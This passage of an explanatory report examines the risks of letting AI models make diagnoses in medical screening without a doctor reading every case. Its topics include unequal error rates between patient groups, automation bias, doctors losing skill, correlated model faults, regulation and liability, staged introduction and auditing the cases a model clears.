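| More errors in one group of patients | Error rates on old images | No |
| Doctors following wrong advice | Experiments with old images | Only reading times |
| Doctors losing skill | Detection rates in colonoscopy | Yes, but the cause is uncertain |
| Doctors misjudging a changed mix of cases | Experiments with mammograms and galaxies | No |
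| Juniors getting less practice | Argument | No |
| One model repeating a mistake everywhere | Arithmetic and technical faults | The faults, but not harm to patients |

### More errors in a minority group

Suppose a service screens 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom belong to a minority group, and 5% of each group are ill. Doctors catch 80% of the ill and wrongly flag 10% of the healthy in both groups. The model catches 88% of the ill and wrongly flags 8% of the healthy in the majority, but 64% and 12% in the minority, perhaps because its training data included few minority patients.

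| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, everyone (500 ill) | 100 | 72 |
| False alarms, everyone (9,500 healthy) | 950 | 798 |
| Misses, majority (450 ill) | 90 | 54 |
| False alarms, majority (8,550 healthy) | 855 | 684 |
| Misses, minority (50 ill) | 10 | 18 |
| False alarms, minority (950 healthy) | 95 | 114 |

Across all patients, the model misses fewer illnesses and raises fewer false alarms than the doctors. But among minority patients, it misses nearly twice as many illnesses as the doctors do and raises a fifth more false alarms.

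An evaluation can reveal this only if it reports the true and false positive rates separately for each group. Accuracy by group isn't enough. If the model gave minority patients scores that were too low, it would miss more of the ill ones but raise fewer false alarms about the healthy ones. With 18 misses and 57 false alarms, its accuracy in the minority would be 92.5%, compared with 89.5% for the doctors.

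The area under the ROC curve can hide the same problem, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients within the group. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise for reducing mammography workload* describes a program meant to clear cancer-free mammograms. Its area under the curve was similar for all ages, races and breast densities. This suggests that the program ranks patients about equally well in each group, but it doesn't show that a single cutoff would wrongly clear the same share of cancers in every group.

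The evaluation also needs enough ill people in the minority. With only 50 such patients, chance could explain the gap between 80% and 64%. A randomised trial would need about 120 ill minority patients in each arm to detect that gap reliably. That means 2,400 minority patients per arm at this prevalence, or about 20,000 for a disease as rare as breast cancer.

A service that knows about the gap can often address it. In the example, leaving the minority patients with doctors and using the model for the rest would produce 64 misses and 779 false alarms, which is better than using the model for everyone.

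Evidence from real programs is mixed. Nash and colleagues mention studies of chest X-rays that found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups, but give no figures. On mammograms, dense breast tissue can hide a tumour. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports that the women whose cancers a commercial program missed had 12% more dense tissue on average than those whose cancers it caught. The difference was 30% for the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. A model with uneven error rates may therefore still be fairer than the doctors it replaces.

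Feng and colleagues suggest that models could reduce inequality by improving diagnosis in places with weaker doctors, and in their test the model replaced a larger share of the doctors who worked only in township clinics. But they compared every doctor with the same model curve, drawn from all the doctors' patients. If the model ranked rural couples less accurately than other couples, that curve would overstate the benefit to rural couples.

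### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. It is broader than the double counting described earlier, because a doctor with automation bias may stop looking for evidence at all.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

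These figures overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare it with correct advice instead of no advice. A real program might also make fewer mistakes, or more obvious ones.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared aided with unaided reading, using real software. Ten readers from the British screening programme assessed 60 mammograms without prompts, then again six weeks later with the software's prompts. On the 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images.

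Some of the program's errors did no harm. On 14 healthy women's mammograms with false prompts, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the program's help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, where the program marked areas with scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the program, but only two did with it. A low score beside a suspicious-looking area may have reassured the readers.

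How much this matters depends on how often the program misses a cancer. Suppose it misses 20 of every 100. At the rates in the experiment, unaided readers would catch about 14 of those 20 and aided readers about 8. Aided readers would need to catch at least six more of the other 80 to make up for the loss. MASAI and PRAIM found more cancers in total with AI, so the gains there probably exceeded any such loss. Women whose cancers a reader would have caught without the program are still worse off, and the totals don't show this.

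The fall from 71% to 39% also weakens the argument that a doctor who reads every image will catch the model's misses. A simulation that combines a model with doctors' old, unaided decisions in effect assumes the 71% figure. The 39% figure is uncertain too, because it comes from 14 cancers, the aided reading always came second, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Experience seems to protect some doctors from being misled by a program's false positives. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which a program had marked aneurysms that weren't there. The least experienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the program and 23% with it. The most experienced rated 63% as unremarkable with and without it. However, each group made only 30 readings under each condition.

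Doctors may also defer to one another, so replacing a colleague's opinion with a program's doesn't necessarily make them less critical. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw a first opinion from either a person or a program. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the program had given it. Final accuracy was still lower with the program as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the program raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

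In routine German screening, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images the program had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged images. The tagged images were probably easier, and the team couldn't time readings without the program, so the difference doesn't prove that radiologists were careless.

Dratsch proposes three remedies in an interview with RSNA, a radiology society: showing the probability of each output, teaching doctors how the system produces its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities is unlikely to be enough on its own, since the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw them and still misused the advice. A protocol can avoid the problem in the cases assigned to doctors by not showing them the model's output.

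### Losing the skill to work without the model

In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced a program for spotting adenomas. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the program was on.

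The researchers compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The doctors may have come to rely on the program's prompts and searched less carefully without them.

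But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with the program. Doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.
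- The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.
- Some doctors may have had a lucky first period. The five women among them went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to the same 22.4%. High early rates tend to fall back even if nobody's skill changes.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all of the later patients were randomly assigned to the unaided group.

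In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the program, still below the original 28.4%. The doctors may have lost skill that the program only partly made up for, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered both later rates.

If the loss of skill is real, it also affects how to read trials of such programs. The program looks useful when 25.3% is compared with the unaided rate in the same months, but harmful when it is compared with the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit because their control groups included doctors who had grown used to the program. The possible harm to patients is less clear, since the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

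A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with a similar program. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before | With the program | After its removal |
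|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. This doesn't rule out a modest loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last period, which could have hidden a loss.

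In the Norwegian study, the doctors had stopped using the program, while in the Polish study they were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. A hospital that uses a program every day and loses it during a breakdown is closer to the Polish situation.

Losing an unaided skill isn't always a harm. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the task, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the program is absent or wrong. They recommend regular sessions with the program switched off, and separate monitoring of doctors' results with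 and without it. In the reply printed after the letter, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

### A different mix of cases for doctors

Doctors' work can also change even when they never see the model's output. If a model reports the clearly normal chest X-rays, radiologists will read a larger share of difficult ones. Nash and colleagues worry that this will tire radiologists and make them less sure of what a normal image looks like. The concern is reasonable, but they offer no measurements.

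In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without knowing the proportion. They caught 81% of the cancers, while the radiologists who had originally screened the women caught 61%. But the three radiologists' specificity was only 67%, compared with 98% in the original screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the three gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. When the three later read the same images with a program set for ordinary screening, their sensitivity fell to 75% and their specificity rose to 86%.

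The changed mix is unlikely to be the only cause. The three radiologists didn't have the women's earlier mammograms or medical histories, and their false alarms had no consequences. Real triage would also change the mix much less. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a professor of radiology at Harvard, points out that removing half of the images from a screening programme would only raise the prevalence of cancer from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Even removing nine in ten would raise it to no more than 4%.

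Evidence is mixed on how removing healthy patients would change doctors' errors. In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which suggests that removing healthy patients should make doctors better at finding disease. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, however, people made more errors on the common kind of image. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were.

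Runs of similar images may explain this. In the uneven sets, the longer people had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. They got no feedback, and their accuracy did not improve over the 150 images. A doctor who has just seen several ill patients might likewise clear the next one because another ill patient would seem suspicious. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment became more willing to flag disease, so a service can't assume it knows which error will increase.

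Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven. Nash and colleagues propose giving radiologists more breaks and adding randomly chosen normal images to their lists. Suppose a model clears 5,000 of 10,000 images and the service returns 500 of the cleared images to the radiologists. They then read 5,500 images instead of 5,000, so the reduction in readings falls from 50% to 45%, but they keep seeing normal images and may find some abnormalities the model missed.

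### Training junior doctors

A trainee who rarely sees normal images will find it harder to learn when to call one normal. Nash and colleagues note that some consider this more difficult than recognising disease. The doctor-level test of Feng and colleagues creates the opposite problem, because it tends to leave juniors' diagnoses in place when their records are short. Feng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between current and future generations of patients.

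Whether training a junior reduces missed diagnoses overall depends partly on how many cases they see afterwards and whether the model improves. Suppose a junior catches an average of 60% of ill patients during their first 2,000 cases and 85% after that, while the model catches 75%, with the same rate of false alarms. At a prevalence of 5%, 100 of the first 2,000 patients are ill. The junior misses 40 of them and the model would have missed 25, so training leads to 15 extra misses. Afterwards, the doctor misses ten fewer than the model per 100 ill patients, and makes up for the extra misses after another 3,000 cases. If the model improves to 85% before then, the doctor may never make up for them on these cases. But the service may still need experienced doctors for cases the model can't handle.

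The calculation also assumes that practice makes doctors better. The Chinese checkups provide little evidence of this. Doctors there rarely learned how the pregnancies ended, and those with more cases were not measurably better at diagnosis. Letting juniors diagnose patients without feedback exposes those patients to errors and may do little to improve the diagnoses that future patients receive.

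Juniors could instead record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, while the model's diagnosis determines the patient's care. The service would later tell them the outcome. This takes juniors' time but doesn't expose patients to their mistakes. Nash and colleagues suggest something similar for radiology, with trainees giving second reports on X-rays the model has classified as normal.

Working with a program doesn't replace such training. A pooled analysis of five trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that these doctors detected adenomas in about seven more patients per 100 when a program helped them. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors also did better with the program, but they showed no clear sign of having learned from it once it was removed.

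### The same mistake everywhere

Fifty doctors will usually make different mistakes at different times. If a single model replaces them, a fault in it can affect every patient at once. So two protocols with the same average error rate can have very different risks of a disastrous year.

Suppose a service sees 1,000 ill patients a year, and that both the doctors and the model miss 20% of them on average. The doctors' errors are independent of one another. The model normally misses 18%, but in one year in 20 a fault raises this to 58%. The last column describes a service that divides its patients equally among four such models, whose faults occur independently.

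| | Fifty doctors | One model | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average misses per year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Expected misses in a year without a fault | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Expected misses in a year with one fault | – | 580 | 280 |
| Chance of at least one fault in a year | – | 5% | 19% |
| Standard deviation of yearly misses | 13 | 88 | 45 |

The doctors would miss more than 250 patients less than once in 10,000 years, while the single model would do so about once in 20 years. Using four models makes faults more common, but each fault affects fewer patients.

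A small correlation between errors is enough to produce this difference. If each of n ill patients has a probability p of being missed, and ρ is the correlation between the errors for any two patients, the variance of the number of misses is

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the single model in the table, ρ is only about 0.05, but it is multiplied by 999, so the variance is almost 50 times as large as it would be with independent errors. Doctors' errors are somewhat correlated too. A correlation of 0.001 would raise the doctors' standard deviation from 13 to 18.

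Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two hospitals use the same program and it misreads a patient's image at the first, it will give the same wrong answer for that image at the second. A woman's next screening may not help much either if the program can't recognise her kind of tumour.

The size of the fault in this example is invented, but real faults can affect many patients at once, as the coding error in the Aberdeen evaluation did. A fault that produced wrong answers would be harder to notice than one that produced no answers, particularly if no doctor looked at the cases the model cleared.

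But a shared fault is easier to repair than the separate mistakes of 50 doctors. Once someone has found it, the service can correct the program, rerun it on the stored images and call back the patients whose results change.

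## What do law and good practice require before and after a model starts deciding?

A fault in a model may harm many patients before anybody finds it. Regulators look for such faults before the model goes on sale. After that, the manufacturer and the health service have to find them, and courts decide who pays when a missed fault harms a patient.

### What regulators allow in December 2026

In the United States, the established programs that work without a clinician are still those that screen for diabetic retinopathy. The Food and Drug Administration's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists software from AEYE Health and Eyenuk in the same category as IDx-DR. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* notes that other AI systems might have followed quickly but have not.

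The FDA required evidence from ordinary clinics. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the agency's decision summary, reports that the people who took the photographs in the 900-patient trial had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded those images without seeing the program's results. The program's sensitivity was above the preset target of 85%, though the confidence interval extended down to 82%. The manufacturer also had to specify which later software changes would need a new FDA review.

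Most AI devices have had much weaker testing. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 24% of which had no clinical performance study. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of 1,357 had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Weak testing matters less for a device that only advises a doctor, as nearly all of them do. In 2026 the FDA refused to exempt radiology software from review before sale. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, one reason was that an error may go unnoticed until it has led to a misdiagnosis. That risk is greater if no doctor looks at the image.

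In the European Union, the AI Act classes most diagnostic software as high-risk. The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes noticing malfunctions, overriding an output and stopping the system. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

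Article 14 does not require a doctor to review each diagnosis. It does require two people to confirm each match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, so lawmakers could have written a similar rule for diagnosis and did not. The most natural reading is that the Act permits a diagnosis no doctor has reviewed, if someone monitors the system and can take cases back from it. A stricter reading is possible, and no court will settle the matter soon. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that Article 14's oversight duty will apply to medical devices only from 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the original date as 2 August 2027.

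Until then, European device law is the main obstacle, and one breast screening product has already met its requirements. In September 2026 Vara, whose software radiologists used in PRAIM, obtained a European certificate for reporting clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM did not test this use. The closest evidence for it is the recalculation by Eisemann and colleagues. National guidelines will determine whether any screening programme adopts it.

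The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS in all four UK countries (Dunbar, 2019, *New guidance for AI in screening*), and ministers decide on changes to screening. In 2023 the committee invited researchers to lead a prospective study of AI in breast screening (UK National Screening Committee, 2023), and the EDITH trial is now recruiting.

The committee's approval would not be enough to take radiologists out of mammography. Nash and colleagues explain that the rule requiring a person to sign every report comes from the regulations on medical radiation. It therefore covers mammograms but not the retinal photographs in Scotland's eye screening. They add that data protection law lets patients opt out of significant decisions made entirely by a machine, so a service would have to keep a human reader available.

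### Who is liable for a wrong diagnosis?

Suppose a model correctly flags a tumour, the doctor overrules it, and the delay harms the patient. Under English law, the doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept the decision and the decision stands up to logical scrutiny. Legal scholars disagree about whether a model's superior accuracy should change this. Some argue that following a reliable model will become part of ordinary competent practice, so ignoring it will be negligent.

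Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average accuracy alone creates no duty to follow a model. A model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, or may be poor at diagnosing a particular kind of patient. Berz would expect doctors to follow a model, or explain why they didn't, only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance for the NHS) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer.

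Berz is right that an average doesn't settle an individual case. But the test of Feng and colleagues compares the model with a particular doctor, which Berz says is usually missing. If a hospital's own records showed that the model dominated one of its doctors, the hospital would find it harder to defend that doctor's overrides. The third condition is also debatable, since a doctor may find an explanation convincing when the answer is wrong.

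A doctor who follows a model's wrong answer is in a stronger legal position if a body such as NICE has endorsed the model. Berz thinks such a doctor has usually acted reasonably, unless they used the model outside its intended scope or ignored other evidence against its answer. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that US malpractice law still generally places liability on physicians, while vendors have limited exposure.

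The way a doctor uses the model can also affect how jurors judge a mistake. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bruno and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors a case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that a program had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the program. The mistake and the harm were the same in both versions. A hospital's lawyers might reasonably prefer that radiologists read scans both before and after the alert, although these were not real trials with expert witnesses.

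When the model decides alone, there is no doctor's decision to call negligent. Nash and colleagues say that no established framework covers this situation, and that some people hold the manufacturer responsible while others hold the hospital responsible. A contract can settle part of the question in advance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries that the program causes.

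New European rules will make it easier to sue manufacturers. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt them. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the rules treat software as a product and make its manufacturer strictly liable, so a patient does not have to prove carelessness. The patient still has to prove a defect, which may be difficult because a program sold with a stated sensitivity of 87% will miss 13 of every 100 ill patients even when it works as described. Pinsent Masons notes that the old rules will continue to cover products on the market before the deadline.

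A service should store the model's score, its cutoff and the software version for every patient, to help whoever has to defend a decision. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it controlled.

### Introducing a model in stages

A certificate shows that a program worked somewhere else, so a service needs to test it on its own patients and equipment before letting it decide. The plan below is for a program that clears low-risk patients, and its percentages are only examples.

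| Stage | Who decides | What has to hold before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Doctors decide every case without seeing the output | The model's misses and the share it would clear are within preset limits |
| Small share | The model clears the 5% of patients with the lowest scores, and a doctor reads all of their images within days | Doctors find few enough misses, and no images get lost between systems |
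| Expansion | The model clears 20%, then 40%, and doctors read a random sample | Each step meets the same limits |

In the second stage, the quick second look reduces the harm from a miss and shows how often the model is wrong. But good results for the lowest-scoring 5% are weak evidence about patients with higher scores, who are more likely to be ill, so each expansion needs a fresh check of the newly cleared group. The service should write down its limits before it sees any results, because by the later stages it will depend on the saved hours.

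A program also needs a rule for returning to full human reading. Vara says that its monitoring system tracks each site's scanners, cancer detection rates and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if they move outside set limits. This works only if enough radiologists are available. If a program clears 57% of women, as in the PRAIM recalculation, and two radiologists read the rest, they make 86 readings per 100 women. Full double reading takes 200. A service that has cut its staff to match the lower figure can't use this safeguard for long.

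### Drift

A model's performance can change after its introduction even if nobody changes the model, which is called drift. Suppose a model clears everyone with a score below 20, and it scores images from a new scanner five points lower. A patient who would have scored 23 now scores 18 and goes home without a doctor seeing the image. Drift can also follow an update to the scanner's software or a change in the population, such as when a screening programme invites a new age group.

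Updates to the model can have the same effect. A service can test the new version on stored images with known diagnoses before using it, although this won't show how the new version handles images from a new scanner. Regulators may not check every update. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it is unsettled which changes to a certified learning system require a new assessment in Europe.

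Some drift is easy to notice because it changes the share of patients the model clears. If that share rises from its usual 50% to 55%, about 1,000 cases are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But a model can also get worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones while clearing the same share. To detect that, doctors have to read some of the images it has cleared.

The cleared images that doctors check should be a random sample. Complaints and incident reports cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and Nash and colleagues warn that staff report few problems with medical devices. Images that doctors ask to see again are also unusual, because something about them prompted the request. In a random sample, every cleared patient has the same chance of selection, so the rate of misses in the sample estimates the rate among all cleared patients. The sampled images are best mixed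 into doctors' ordinary lists, since a doctor who knows that the program has cleared an image may look less carefully.

### How many cleared cases should doctors read?

Suppose doctors read 3,000 randomly chosen cleared cases and find no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that probability falls to 5%:

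(1 − m)^3,000 = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

If the miss rate were higher, more than 95% of samples this size would contain at least one miss. With one miss in the sample, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 630, and with two to about 1 in 480. The calculation assumes that doctors recognise every miss. If they recognise only 70%, a sample with no recognised misses gives an upper bound of 1 in 700.

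Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on the disease. It would be an excellent rate for the chest X-ray programs described earlier, which might miss an abnormality in one of every 100 images they sign off, but it is too high for breast screening. A program that clears 57% of women and misses one cancer per 1,000 cleared would miss 57 cancers per 100,000 women screened. Radiologists using the program in PRAIM found about 670 per 100,000, so a sample of 3,000 with no missed cancers could not rule out missing about one cancer in 12.

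Such a sample would also detect drift poorly. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 women whose images the program had tagged as normal. Even if that rate tripled, rereading the images of 3,000 such women would have about a 30% chance of finding no cancers. An average PRAIM site would need almost three months to clear 3,000 women, even if radiologists reread all of their images. Breast programmes therefore have to pool samples from many sites and follow up interval cancers, while using faster signals, such as the share of women cleared, to monitor each site.

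### Should a doctor have to review every case?

Auditing would matter much less if a doctor reviewed every case and reliably caught the model's mistakes. Supporters of mandatory review also want an identifiable person who can explain the diagnosis and answer for it. The doctor may have information the model lacks, such as the symptoms on the request form, and may notice a technical fault that affects many patients. Patients seem to want a doctor's review too. Nash and colleagues cite a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

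But review takes time that other patients need. Nash and colleagues report a 30% shortfall of radiologists in Britain and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that had waited more than 30 days for a report. Some of the patients waiting have an undiagnosed cancer, and radiologists would reach them sooner if they didn't have to confirm thousands of normal images. In PRAIM, radiologists found very few cancers in the images tagged normal.

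The review may also be a formality, in which case the doctor bears the blame for the model's mistakes but corrects few of them. In the British experiment on automation bias, readers caught far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they saw its prompts than when they didn't. Fear of lawsuits could make this worse. Baird, one of the researchers on the mock-jury study, describes growing pressure on radiologists not to disagree with AI, because an override that turns out to be wrong is powerful evidence against them.

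Someone should answer for every diagnosis, but that could be the hospital that chose the protocol or the manufacturer that sold the program, rather than a doctor who glanced at the image. The stronger argument for mandatory review is that doctors catch errors, and a service can test whether its own doctors do. It can take old images that the model wrongly cleared, slip them into the doctors' lists with the model's output attached, and count how many errors the doctors catch. If they catch most of them, the reviews may be worth the time. If they catch few, the service could ask doctors to record an opinion before they see the output or, where the law allows it, use the review time for patients who are still waiting for a first reading.
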